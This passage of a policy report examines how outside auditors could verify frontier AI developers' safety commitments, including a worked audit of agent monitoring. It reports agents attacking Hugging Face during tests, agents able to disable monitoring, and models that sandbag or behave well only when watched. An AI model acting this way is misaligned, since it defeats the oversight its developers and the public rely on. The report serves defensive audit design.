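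*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) raises the problem of a growing patchwork of state laws. The differences are manageable so far, since a developer can meet all three states' deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, though it has to send the report to several offices. Separate audits would be more wasteful, especially if ten states each required one. The existing laws include provisions to avoid this. California's SB 813 directs officials to accept work done for similar requirements where practicable, and Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal law is at least as strict on incident reports and audits. The FRONTIER Act might qualify. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker national one, however, developers would have less paperwork but the public would have less reason to believe them.

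## What would adequate verification of an AI developer's commitments require?

Adequate verification would give auditors records that the people being checked can't alter, and would let auditors decide what to examine, whom to interview and what to publish. Even with a legal right to a developer's records, an auditor has to know which ones to ask for and how far to trust them. Auditors could already check some commitments this way, such as a promise to monitor every AI agent, but they can't yet establish with much confidence that a model won't try to escape its developer's control, or that a developer isn't hiding an entire training run.

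### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit of an AI developer can give. Their judgments below date from January 2026. The costs are very uncertain, and they assumed that significant investment would begin soon when they gave dates for the upper two levels.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Ready | Cost |
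|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | One system's answers and written reasoning, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
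| 3: High | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff; safety-related messages; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves and short-notice inspections | That nobody has a method of cheating unknown to the system's designers | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

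Suppose a developer promises to test every model before its staff use it. A level 1 auditor can test one model and read the policy. A level 2 auditor can also repeat some of the company's tests, read the records of the decision to release the model, and ask staff whether they follow the policy. These checks should be enough to catch sloppiness. But neither auditor would reliably discover a model the company had trained in secret, because both examine only the systems they know about.

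A level 3 auditor would look for the secret model by accounting for the company's computing power. If its chips could do 100 units of work in a year and the known projects explain only 80, the auditor can ask about the other 20. Brundage and colleagues say this accounting is hard to do well, and as of January they thought level 3 was at least very difficult. Level 3 also needs institutions that AI auditing lacks, such as a source of payment other than the developer and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports.

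At level 4, the auditor assumes that the company may forge the accounts too. The chips would have to produce proof of what they had run, and several audit teams would have to use different tools so that a single trick couldn't defeat them all. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought this was infeasible and would probably need government involvement. They have in mind uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. For now, they recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

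The case for giving auditors deeper access rests mainly on argument and on practice in other industries. A direct test would audit one developer at two levels of access and compare the findings. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to this. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data, interviewed staff and read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This would have been hard to discover from the public version alone.

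Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also reviewed part of the August report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had much less to work with because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer who sees only the report can find a weak argument but will usually miss a false statement of fact.

### Where the proposals disagree

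The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations (METR, 2025). Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, and their pay may not depend on what they find. They must also have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) quotes this condition and points out that AEF-1 doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. An evaluator and a developer could therefore both accept the standard and still disagree about whether the evaluator needs the monitoring logs.

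*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum that more than 100 people signed in September, calls on every frontier developer to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them full editorial control. Under its conditions, developers may not own or govern these organisations, or do other significant business with them. The restriction on other business would be a problem for Goodfire, which wants to sell its technology to AI developers.

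METR published its own proposal in October. It wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These conditions would fill a gap in the OpenAI agreements, under which Apollo and Transluce can talk only to staff OpenAI has approved.

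The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives outsiders a smaller role. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work "when implemented in appropriate contexts". Some of the assessors it describes provide expertise or extra staff during busy periods of testing, rather than checking the company's claims. The right mix depends on factors such as how close a model is to a dangerous capability and what expertise the company already has.

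This is a reasonable way to buy technical help but a poor way to decide which developers need checking. A developer that underestimates its model will also underestimate its need for an outside assessment. The open letter avoids this problem by asking every frontier developer to accept evaluators, whatever it thinks of its own risks.

The reformers also disagree about how auditors should be paid. AEF-1 and the letter rule out payment that depends on the findings. Brundage and colleagues agree with this rule but don't think it is enough, because an auditor on a fixed fee may still fear losing next year's contract. The Gujarat experiment supports their view, although it tested independent payment only together with other reforms.

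In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for auditing. She considers auditing a valuable role for outsiders, but notes that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A developer can publish good results on a test of its model's behaviour, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether training improved the behaviour or just taught the model to pass the test. Cotra would rather see the evidence made public so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

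Her objection is strong against a certificate that a model is safe, because an auditor who issues one based on confidential evidence asks the public to trust a judgement that experts don't yet know how to make. The objection is much weaker against a company's promise about what it does with its own computers.

### Checking one commitment from end to end

Suppose a developer promises that "all internal agent activity is monitored". An auditor would first have to define the terms. "Internal" should include agents in training and testing as well as those that help staff, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. It should also include any agents that other agents start. "Monitored" could mean that a computer stores a record nobody reads, so the promise should require an automated monitor to check each action within, say, five minutes, and a person to look at every alert within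 an hour. The auditor also needs a unit to count, such as a run, which is everything one agent does on one task from start to finish.

The next step is to get a complete list of runs. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to the company's chips, is a better source for this than the monitoring team's own log, which leaves out any run the monitor missed. Engineers need the scheduler's records to be accurate because they use it to share out expensive chips, much as managers at Upper Big Branch needed accurate production books. Neither the monitoring team nor the agents should be able to edit these records. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents could disable monitoring, and METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, according to METR's *Updates*.

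Before any sampling, comparing the scheduler's list of runs with the monitor's may settle whether the company kept its promise. If the scheduler shows 10 million runs in three months and the monitor has records of 9.94 million, the company left 60,000 runs unmonitored and broke its promise.

Even if the totals match, the auditor still has to find out whether the monitor worked during each run. The company should first hand over a digital fingerprint of the whole log, a short code that changes if anyone edits any entry. The auditor should then pick runs at random to check. If the auditor picked first, the company could fix the chosen records before handing them over, as Carnival's teams repaired ships before audits.

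Suppose the auditor examines 3,000 runs and finds no failures. If the monitor had failed in 0.1% of all runs, the chance of drawing 3,000 good ones would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. When no failures are found, dividing 3 by the number of runs examined gives approximately this limit.

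| Random records examined, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that could remain in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

An auditor could disprove the claim that the company monitored "all" activity with one bad record, but couldn't prove it even with 300,000 good ones. A developer that expects occasional failures should promise a maximum failure rate and commit to disclosing any failure it finds. If the auditor finds one failure among the 3,000 records, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 0.16%, or roughly 16,000 runs.

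A disaster can also occur when the overall failure rate is small. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If 700 of the 10 million runs went unmonitored, a random sample of 3,000 would have only about a 19% chance of including any of them. The auditor should therefore take a separate sample from the most dangerous work. If all 700 were among 50,000 runs that tested agents' hacking skills, a random sample of 300 of those runs would have more than a 98% chance of including at least one.

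These limits assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor's reviewers notice only half of them, the limit from 3,000 records doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 runs. Much of the reviewing will have to be automated, because 300,000 records at ten minutes each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. But the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that AI reviewers were often wrong. The auditor can measure how often reviewers miss failures by slipping in records with known gaps. If the reviewers spot all 60 planted gaps, they are probably missing fewer than 5%.

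The auditor should test the monitor in a similar way. An agent under the auditor's control could try to contact a server outside its sandbox, which the auditor would own to prevent harm. The monitoring team shouldn't know when this will happen. There is good evidence that such tests find real problems. Besides the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI, a METR employee found several in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems in three weeks in early 2026. But a monitor that catches every planted agent could still miss an agent that uses a trick the auditor didn't think of.

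Interviews can help the auditor decide which records to examine more closely. People who have worked on the monitor could tell the auditor when it was last switched off, who can exempt a run, and whether any agents work on machines that the scheduler doesn't cover. The auditor should choose whom to interview and speak to enough people that managers can't guess who said what. If an engineer says the monitor was off one weekend in October, the auditor can pull every record from that weekend without naming the engineer.

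Finally, the auditor should report the dates covered, the number of runs, the sample size, the results of the planted tests, any refused requests and what the audit couldn't establish. In this example, agents might have run on rented computers that weren't on any list the auditor saw. Bills from cloud companies would help the auditor find these, but a company determined to deceive could pay through another firm. The audit is therefore close to Brundage and colleagues' level 2, with a little of the computer accounting from level 3. It doesn't show whether the monitor will still work next month, or whether the agents are safe.

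### Models that change, and models that recognise a test

Developers may change their models within weeks, so even a good audit can quickly go out of date. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered the company's models as of July 15, but METR published it on November 5, about 16 weeks later, and the models had probably changed by then.

Brundage and colleagues propose matching how often auditors check something to how often it changes. Auditors might review how a company makes safety decisions once a year, examine each big training run when it happens, and use software to check the monitors continuously. They would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse automatically if any of them changed. Aviation and information security already use versions of this idea. It is less mature for AI because there is no agreement on how large a change should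 trigger a new check. Auditors would never finish if they had to check every small update, but checking only new models would let a developer remove a safeguard from an old model without losing its certificate.

The auditor also has to confirm that the model under test is the one in use. One method is to give both models the same questions and compare the patterns in their answers. Brundage and colleagues include this at level 2, so they thought it would be feasible by mid-2026.

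Some models may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only while they expect someone to check. Auditors can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning and internal calculations. They can also test a version trained to help even with dangerous requests, which gives a better idea of the worst the model could do. Researchers are still developing these methods, and a clean result doesn't prove that the model was trying its hardest.

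A more practical remedy is to examine what models did during ordinary work. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in none of 1,000 tests but in 1% of real tasks. More tests of the same kind might never reveal this, but a random sample of 300 real tasks would have about a 95% chance of including a violation. Monitoring logs are useful for the same reason. This argument assumes the model can't tell which tasks an auditor will later read, which is another reason to choose them after the work is done.

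Giving evaluators enough time is a simpler problem. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. More time would let evaluators repeat tests that gave surprising results and design new ones for that model. But longer evaluations would take more of the developer's staff time and could delay a release.

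### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

A careless or dishonest auditor who let a model's weights leak could cause the harm the audit was meant to prevent. Even limited access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that a skilled outsider can work out a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word.

Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models and used up a lot of its credits. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026). It also limits who knows what through six levels of confidentiality, with code names for unreleased models at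 the strictest level (METR, 2026).

The most mature remedy is for auditors to work on the developer's premises and computers, as they already do at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can also let auditors run specified tests on a model's internal calculations without giving them the weights. A more ambitious option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip where two parties can run a test without seeing each other's secrets. This would also protect the auditor, because a developer that can see the test questions can train its next model to answer them. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried enclaves, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

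Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Evaluators can answer most questions about monitoring without knowing a model's design. The lack of privileged documents limits them more, as Volkswagen's monitor found.

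### Who will do the work, and who will pay?

Few people can do these audits. METR lists 27 technical staff, and six of its employees are now at Anthropic alone. Many other experts work for AI developers or own shares in them. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters story, published in The Indian Express, reports that companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse.

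Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and letting specialists work under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole report. Large professional firms could supply people to check records, while AI researchers test the models. This division of work is plausible because much of the monitoring audit is ordinary record-checking, but few such partnerships exist yet. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

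Staff may be scarcer than money, at least for METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. At $1 million each, that would pay for about 70 level 2 audits, far more than its staff could carry out. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, which it would have to replace if they became hostile.

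Donations are an unreliable way to fund a permanent verification system. Donors can lose interest, and a group that depends on them may favour dramatic findings. Fees from developers are worse because they can compromise an auditor's independence, which other professions question when one client provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's income. An AI auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and there are hardly that many frontier developers. A levy on all developers, paid into a fund that they don't control, would avoid this problem. The Gujarat experiment is evidence for that model, but it involved pollution readings that someone else could easily repeat. Whether the model would work for judgements about AI is debatable.

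### Protecting the people who talk

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones, according to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

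Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the employees shared. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks trade secrets. But whatever the reason for these dismissals, they will make other employees more cautious, and evaluators will learn less. A clear rule agreed in advance would help both sides. Staff could tell accredited evaluators anything relevant to the audit, and the evaluators would be liable if they leaked it. Someone outside the company should also review any dismissal that follows such a conversation.

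There is good evidence that employees matter, since a ship's engineer exposed the crimes on the *Caribbean Princess*. There is less evidence about which protections encourage people to speak up, beyond Solow's impressions at Carnival. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewarding employees who reveal hidden computing. Rewards might work well on employees who already plan to leave, but they could also attract false reports.

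### What auditors may publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. According to The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control as late as October 5. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

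Anthropic's terms now depend on the evaluator. Evaluators at the lowest of three access levels need its approval to publish, while METR, at the highest, does not. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. Requiring new evaluators to get approval at first might prevent some accidental leaks, but it also lets the company see how critical they are before granting them more access.

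Jurkovic and colleagues worked under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about their review, but the public would never have seen a vetoed one, so published reviews can't show how often companies use a veto.

Redactions can weaken a report even when the company has no veto. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies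 how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

His argument is serious, but it is Anthropic's judgement about its own secrets. METR reduced the damage by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. As a further safeguard, a regulator or another body with no stake in the company could receive the full report and decide disputes about redactions. Brundage and colleagues want such a body to receive full reports at level 3. As far as the published agreements show, no AI developer has tried this with an evaluator's report, so the case for it rests on argument.

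### Who checks the auditors, and who can stop a model?

An auditor can be lazy or too friendly with a client, and the public can't repeat an audit based on confidential records. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the monitoring example, that body could use the frozen log to recheck a few dozen of the 3,000 runs on the auditor's list. Gujarat provides some evidence for rechecks, but they were tested there only in combination with other changes. Brundage and colleagues also cite research on financial auditing in which results improved when lead auditors were required to sign their findings.

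The overseer would also need a rule for missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. For example, if OpenAI refused to hand over its alert records for October, the auditor would report that it could not confirm any monitoring that month, and would not base a favourable conclusion on the other eleven months. This would give the company a reason to cooperate even without the threat of a fine. Someone independent would have to judge whether a refusal was justified, because auditors can make unreasonable requests.

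Deciding who may stop a model's training or release is harder. Under a voluntary framework, an evaluator can disagree with a developer about a danger, but the developer decides what to do about it. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

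Giving evaluators the power to stop training would make them harder to ignore, but it would also make developers much more reluctant to let them in and would turn a few technical experts into unelected regulators. It seems better for evaluators to report what they find and for a regulator or court to decide what to do. This arrangement can still fail if the regulator is misled, as happened when the NRC put off closing the Davis-Besse reactor after the company misled it. The official with the power to stop a model should therefore hear directly from the evaluators.

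A release decision also comes too late for some dangers, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. For these dangers, a developer could agree in advance to pause specific work when a specific check fails. For instance, if the monitor stopped working, every agent with internet access would stop until someone fixed the monitor. An auditor could test this rule by switching off the monitor in a harmless experiment and timing how long the agents kept running.
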